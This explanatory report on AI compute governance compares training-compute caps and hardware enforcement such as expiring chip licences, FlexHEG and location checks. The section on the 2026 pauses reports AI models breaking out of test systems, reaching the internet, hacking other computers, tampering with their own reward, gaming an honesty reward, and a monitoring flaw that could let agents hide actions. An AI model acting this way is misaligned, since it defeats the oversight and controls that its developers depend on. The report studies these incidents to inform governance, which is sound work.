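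| Proposal | Cap on the total | Cap on the rate | Licensing or monitoring starts at | H100s that reach the total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | None listed | 10²² FLOP or 16 H100s | 325 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed | 3,250 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 325,000 |
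| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 325,000 |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train on 2,048 chips. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed GPT-4.5, whose pre-training took perhaps 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but training compute growing fivefold a year would have reached that cap in less than another year.

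The treaty has a separate cap on post-training. Without it, developers could use reinforcement learning to make an existing model much more capable while staying under the cap on new runs. The post-training cap is tight by current standards, since Xiaomi's spending on reinforcement learning would buy about 37 times as much compute at 2024 prices as this cap allows.

It is less clear whether 10²⁵ FLOP is a cap at all. Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the strict limits, above which training is prohibited, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny", which would make it a threshold. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the difference probably reflects loose wording, but in a treaty it would determine whether a larger run had to stop.

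### Why a proposal may cap both the total and the rate

At full utilisation, a 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster performs 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A 10¹⁹ FLOP/s cluster would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. At 40% utilisation, the same runs would take about 289 days and nearly eight years.

If a law caps only the total compute used in training, officials may have very little time to enforce it. A million H100s running at full speed could do the second half of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in six days. The same half would take 58 days at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 19 months at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so an agency that needs a month to respond could stop either of these slower runs in time. The rate of computation is also easier to check than the total, because inspectors can count chips without reconstructing everything the developer has done with them.

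If a law caps only the rate of computation, a developer can still reach any total by training for longer. For example, a year of training at 10²⁰ FLOP/s uses 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

When a plan limits both the total amount of computation and its rate, one limit may account for nearly all of the restriction. A developer who expects methods to become three times as efficient each year does best with a run of about 11 months, as under the limit on rented computing. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, that run could total at most 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cap on the total in *A Narrow Path* would rarely have any effect. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it could total 2.9 × 10²⁷, and both limits in *Keep the Future Human* would matter. Unlike a cap on training compute, a cap on rate can also restrict how intensively a company uses a finished model.

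### Limits that hardware could enforce

A written cap on training depends on developers obeying it, just as a speed limit depends on drivers. Several researchers want to build the limit into the chip, which would put it at the hard end of Brownsword's spectrum. Ansari rates the readiness of these mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative.

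One idea is to slow the links between groups of chips. Chips in a pre-authorised group, or pod, could exchange data at full speed but would be limited to sending less than 1 gigabyte a second to any chip outside it. An H100 chip exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with others in its server. Ansari considers such chips speculative, although governments could limit the size of clusters sooner by other means.

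But engineers can train with much less communication. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, so a full set of 16-bit updates takes up 20 gigabytes, and each pod can send 1 gigabyte a second. If the pods exchange updates after every one-second step, each step takes 21 seconds, which makes the run impractically slow. If they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the delay adds just 4% to the training time. The model may learn somewhat less well, but Ansari reports that startups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody has worked out a limit that would stop frontier training and still permit ordinary scientific computing.

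Expiring licences would limit how many operations a chip can perform. The chip would hold an allowance that shrinks with every operation, and it would need a digitally signed licence from an authority to refill it. If an authority gave each of 10,000 H100s an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, the cluster could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 29 days at 40% utilisation. In one version, a chip whose licence runs out drops to 1% of its normal performance, so the next 10²⁵ FLOP would take eight years.

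In a design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence independently. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. H100s already have counters that record operations, but these were designed for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari puts expiring licences in the research and development category.

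A licence of this kind limits the total computation the chips can perform across all the tasks they are used for. A developer could use the whole allowance on one run, divide it among fifty, or move a half-trained model to another cluster with a fresh allowance. To enforce a cap on individual runs, the authority would also have to know which run each chip was being used for.

Multiparty approval would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as two officers must both act to launch a nuclear missile. Ansari calls this speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what happens when a keyholder fails to respond. Requiring fewer signatures would reduce delays. If five governments each respond on time in 95% of cases, requiring all five signatures would delay nearly a quarter of legitimate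 runs, while requiring any three would delay about one in 900.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. FlexHEG could count operations and confirm what data and training techniques the developer used. It is therefore the only one of these mechanisms that might control the content of training, although someone would still have to write rules about which data and techniques are acceptable.

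FlexHEG also needs research and development, and its effect on a chip's speed is unknown. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would reach general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Location checks

Checking a chip's location is much closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't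 prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies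 on a congressional press release, says that the bill requires location verification. Both could be right if companies may verify locations through inspections and records.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill would now direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the same week, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits.

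Checking a chip's location helps enforce limits on access but doesn't limit the size of a training run. A chip in Singapore passes the check whether the customer training a model on it is in Singapore or Beijing.

### The case for a cap and four objections

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for stopping large runs in advance because tests of a finished model can find only the dangers testers thought to look for. If larger runs are more likely to produce unexpected abilities, limiting their size reduces the risk without anyone having to predict those abilities. The argument depends on capability following compute fairly closely, an assumption weakened by the success of GPT-5 and of models trained with much less compute. But it requires only that runs far beyond past experience be riskier than runs within it, not that the relation be exact.

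A common objection is that whoever controls the limit gains enormous power. A government that could switch off chips in other countries could threaten their hospitals and banks as well as their AI laboratories. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote shut-off, ahead of any technical problem, because many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage. The usual reply is that several independent governments should have to agree before a chip stops.

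Sharing control of chip licences among several governments helps, but the voting rule matters. If a licence lasts until all of them vote to withdraw it, one ally can protect a country that breaks the cap. One hostile government can shut down everybody's chips if licences expire unless all of them vote to renew. A majority vote would prevent any single government from doing either, but it would let three governments out of five act against the other two. Nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Applying it only to large training clusters would mean fewer chips could be shut down, although those chips often serve customers when they are not training.

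A thief who stole the signing key could release every chip from its limit or disable them all. Secure areas inside ordinary processors have a poor record, and researchers have broken Intel's version, SGX, several times. FlexHEG concentrates its protection in one processor, which is easier to shield but fails completely if someone gets in. Petrie's design instead has thousands of security blocks, but they lie exposed across the chip.

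Ansari replies that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. International nuclear inspectors rely on equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, and chips could work the same way. This standard is more realistic, but a chip that only records tampering does not stop it. An inspector still has to visit, notice the damage and have the authority to act on it. Millions of chips already in use also lack these protections and will keep working for years.

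The third objection is that a fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the cap when broad capability tests show that a model has reached a known level with less compute than before. This solves the problem of choosing a number but makes enforcement harder. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, or in less than four years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. A violator could then train it in 90 days with 325 H100s instead of 325,000.

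Such a site would be very hard to find. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, satellite images reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment, but the cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They think officials could still supervise known chips as the cap falls, since they could cut the power to a registered site as a last resort. It should also still be possible to track new chips while only a few factories can make them. A low cap is therefore much more practical if countries register and track chips before they need one. The slow development of chip limits is also a problem, because the cap might have to fall a thousandfold before they are in wide use.

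The last objection is that capability may jump when a cap ends. Suppose a cap holds runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, while each year the compute that developers could afford grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient. When the cap ends, a developer could start a run 125 times as large with methods 27 times as efficient, equivalent to about 3,400 times as much compute. Without the cap, the industry would have reached the same point through several generations of models, and people could have learned from each one.

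This example probably overstates the jump. Companies that expect the cap to last have less reason to buy chips for training, and research into better methods needs large experiments that the cap would forbid. A government could also raise the cap fivefold each year instead of removing it, so that developers would still train the intermediate models. Two of the four proposals, the treaty and the Compute Pause Button, would also limit chip production, so fewer unused chips would accumulate. The objection is strongest against a short cap with a known end date, because developers would have a strong reason to stockpile chips.

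### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. No government ordered these pauses.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
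| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model that got limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some tasks | Break-ins by Claude models during tests |

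OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped some reinforcement learning while it isolated its training systems from the internet and extended its monitoring. OpenAI described the run that stayed on hold as the largest planned reinforcement learning run on its frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* describes it more broadly, as the biggest run OpenAI had ever planned. The run restarted ten days later, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

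The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

Anthropic's pause was also narrower than some reports suggested. Nolan (2026) writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and graders), and that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

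None of these decisions rested on a compute rule. OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, and OpenAI's tests could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Size played an informal part, because the company continued with smaller runs while it held back the largest. Like advocates of caps, OpenAI treated scale as a reason for caution, but it chose the scale itself and could change its mind at any time.

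The companies also corrected training problems that no compute limit can fix. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating in more than 10% of the environments in use.

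Anthropic later tested how much such tasks matter by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test system, attacked other computers and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved nearly as badly. This is close to the experiment missing from the Hugging Face case. A full comparison would also need a copy trained for just as long on repaired versions of the environments, because the misbehaving model had more training as well as worse tasks.

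OpenAI also uses software to monitor its more capable models for signs of unauthorised behaviour as they use tools, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a serious security boundary and staff can't show that it is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

This monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If another developer divided its reinforcement learning compute as Xiaomi did, using 43.8% to generate attempts, monitoring would add almost 9% to the total. A chip that only counted operations would deduct the monitoring from the developer's allowance, along with any training the developer later discarded. Strict hardware limits could therefore leave careful developers with less compute for training unless the authority allowed extra for safety work.

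Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In October the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

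### From separate pauses to a common one

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is short compared with American models' estimated lead of six to eight months over Chinese ones, but long enough to matter to an American rival. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 technology employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and Anthropic urged AI companies to agree soon on a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. The word "lawful" matters because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

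The government's main response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures limits compute, and the accord is not legally enforceable. The three chip bills that Congress was attaching to the defence package in December would not cap a training run either, because they concern who may buy, use or service equipment and where chips are.

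### Who sets the limit and who can stop the run

The five questions give quite different answers for a cap, a limit inside the chip and a voluntary pause.

| | Legal cap | Limit in the chip | Voluntary pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Total operations or processing rate | Operations, links or location of each chip | Whatever the company chooses, such as certain tasks or models |
| Timing | Before a run if it needs approval; otherwise during or after | During | During |
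| Developer's choice | Decisive, unless inspectors or hardware enforce the cap | Small; the chip maker and licensing authority decide | Decisive |
| Measurement | By the developer or an inspector | By the chip | By the company |
| Correction | An order to stop, or punishment | The chip slows down or stops | The company stops, undoes or repairs the training |

An authority would have every part of a direct control on total training compute if it combined a legal cap to set the target, chips that count operations to measure use, and licences that expire. Neither the cap nor the chips would be enough alone. The combination would pass Ashby's test, because it would hold the number of operations steady even if chips became cheaper and investors offered more money, but it would have no effect on a grader that rewards cheating.

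A company's own systems can correct the grader, but the company sets the target, and its leaders can relax it when a competitor gets ahead. Under OpenAI's framework, its leaders can approve or reject the safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. A government could remove some of that discretion while keeping the speed of the company's system by legally requiring developers to stop a run when a serious alert remains unexplained and giving an outside auditor access to the alerts. A compute threshold could determine which developers must comply.
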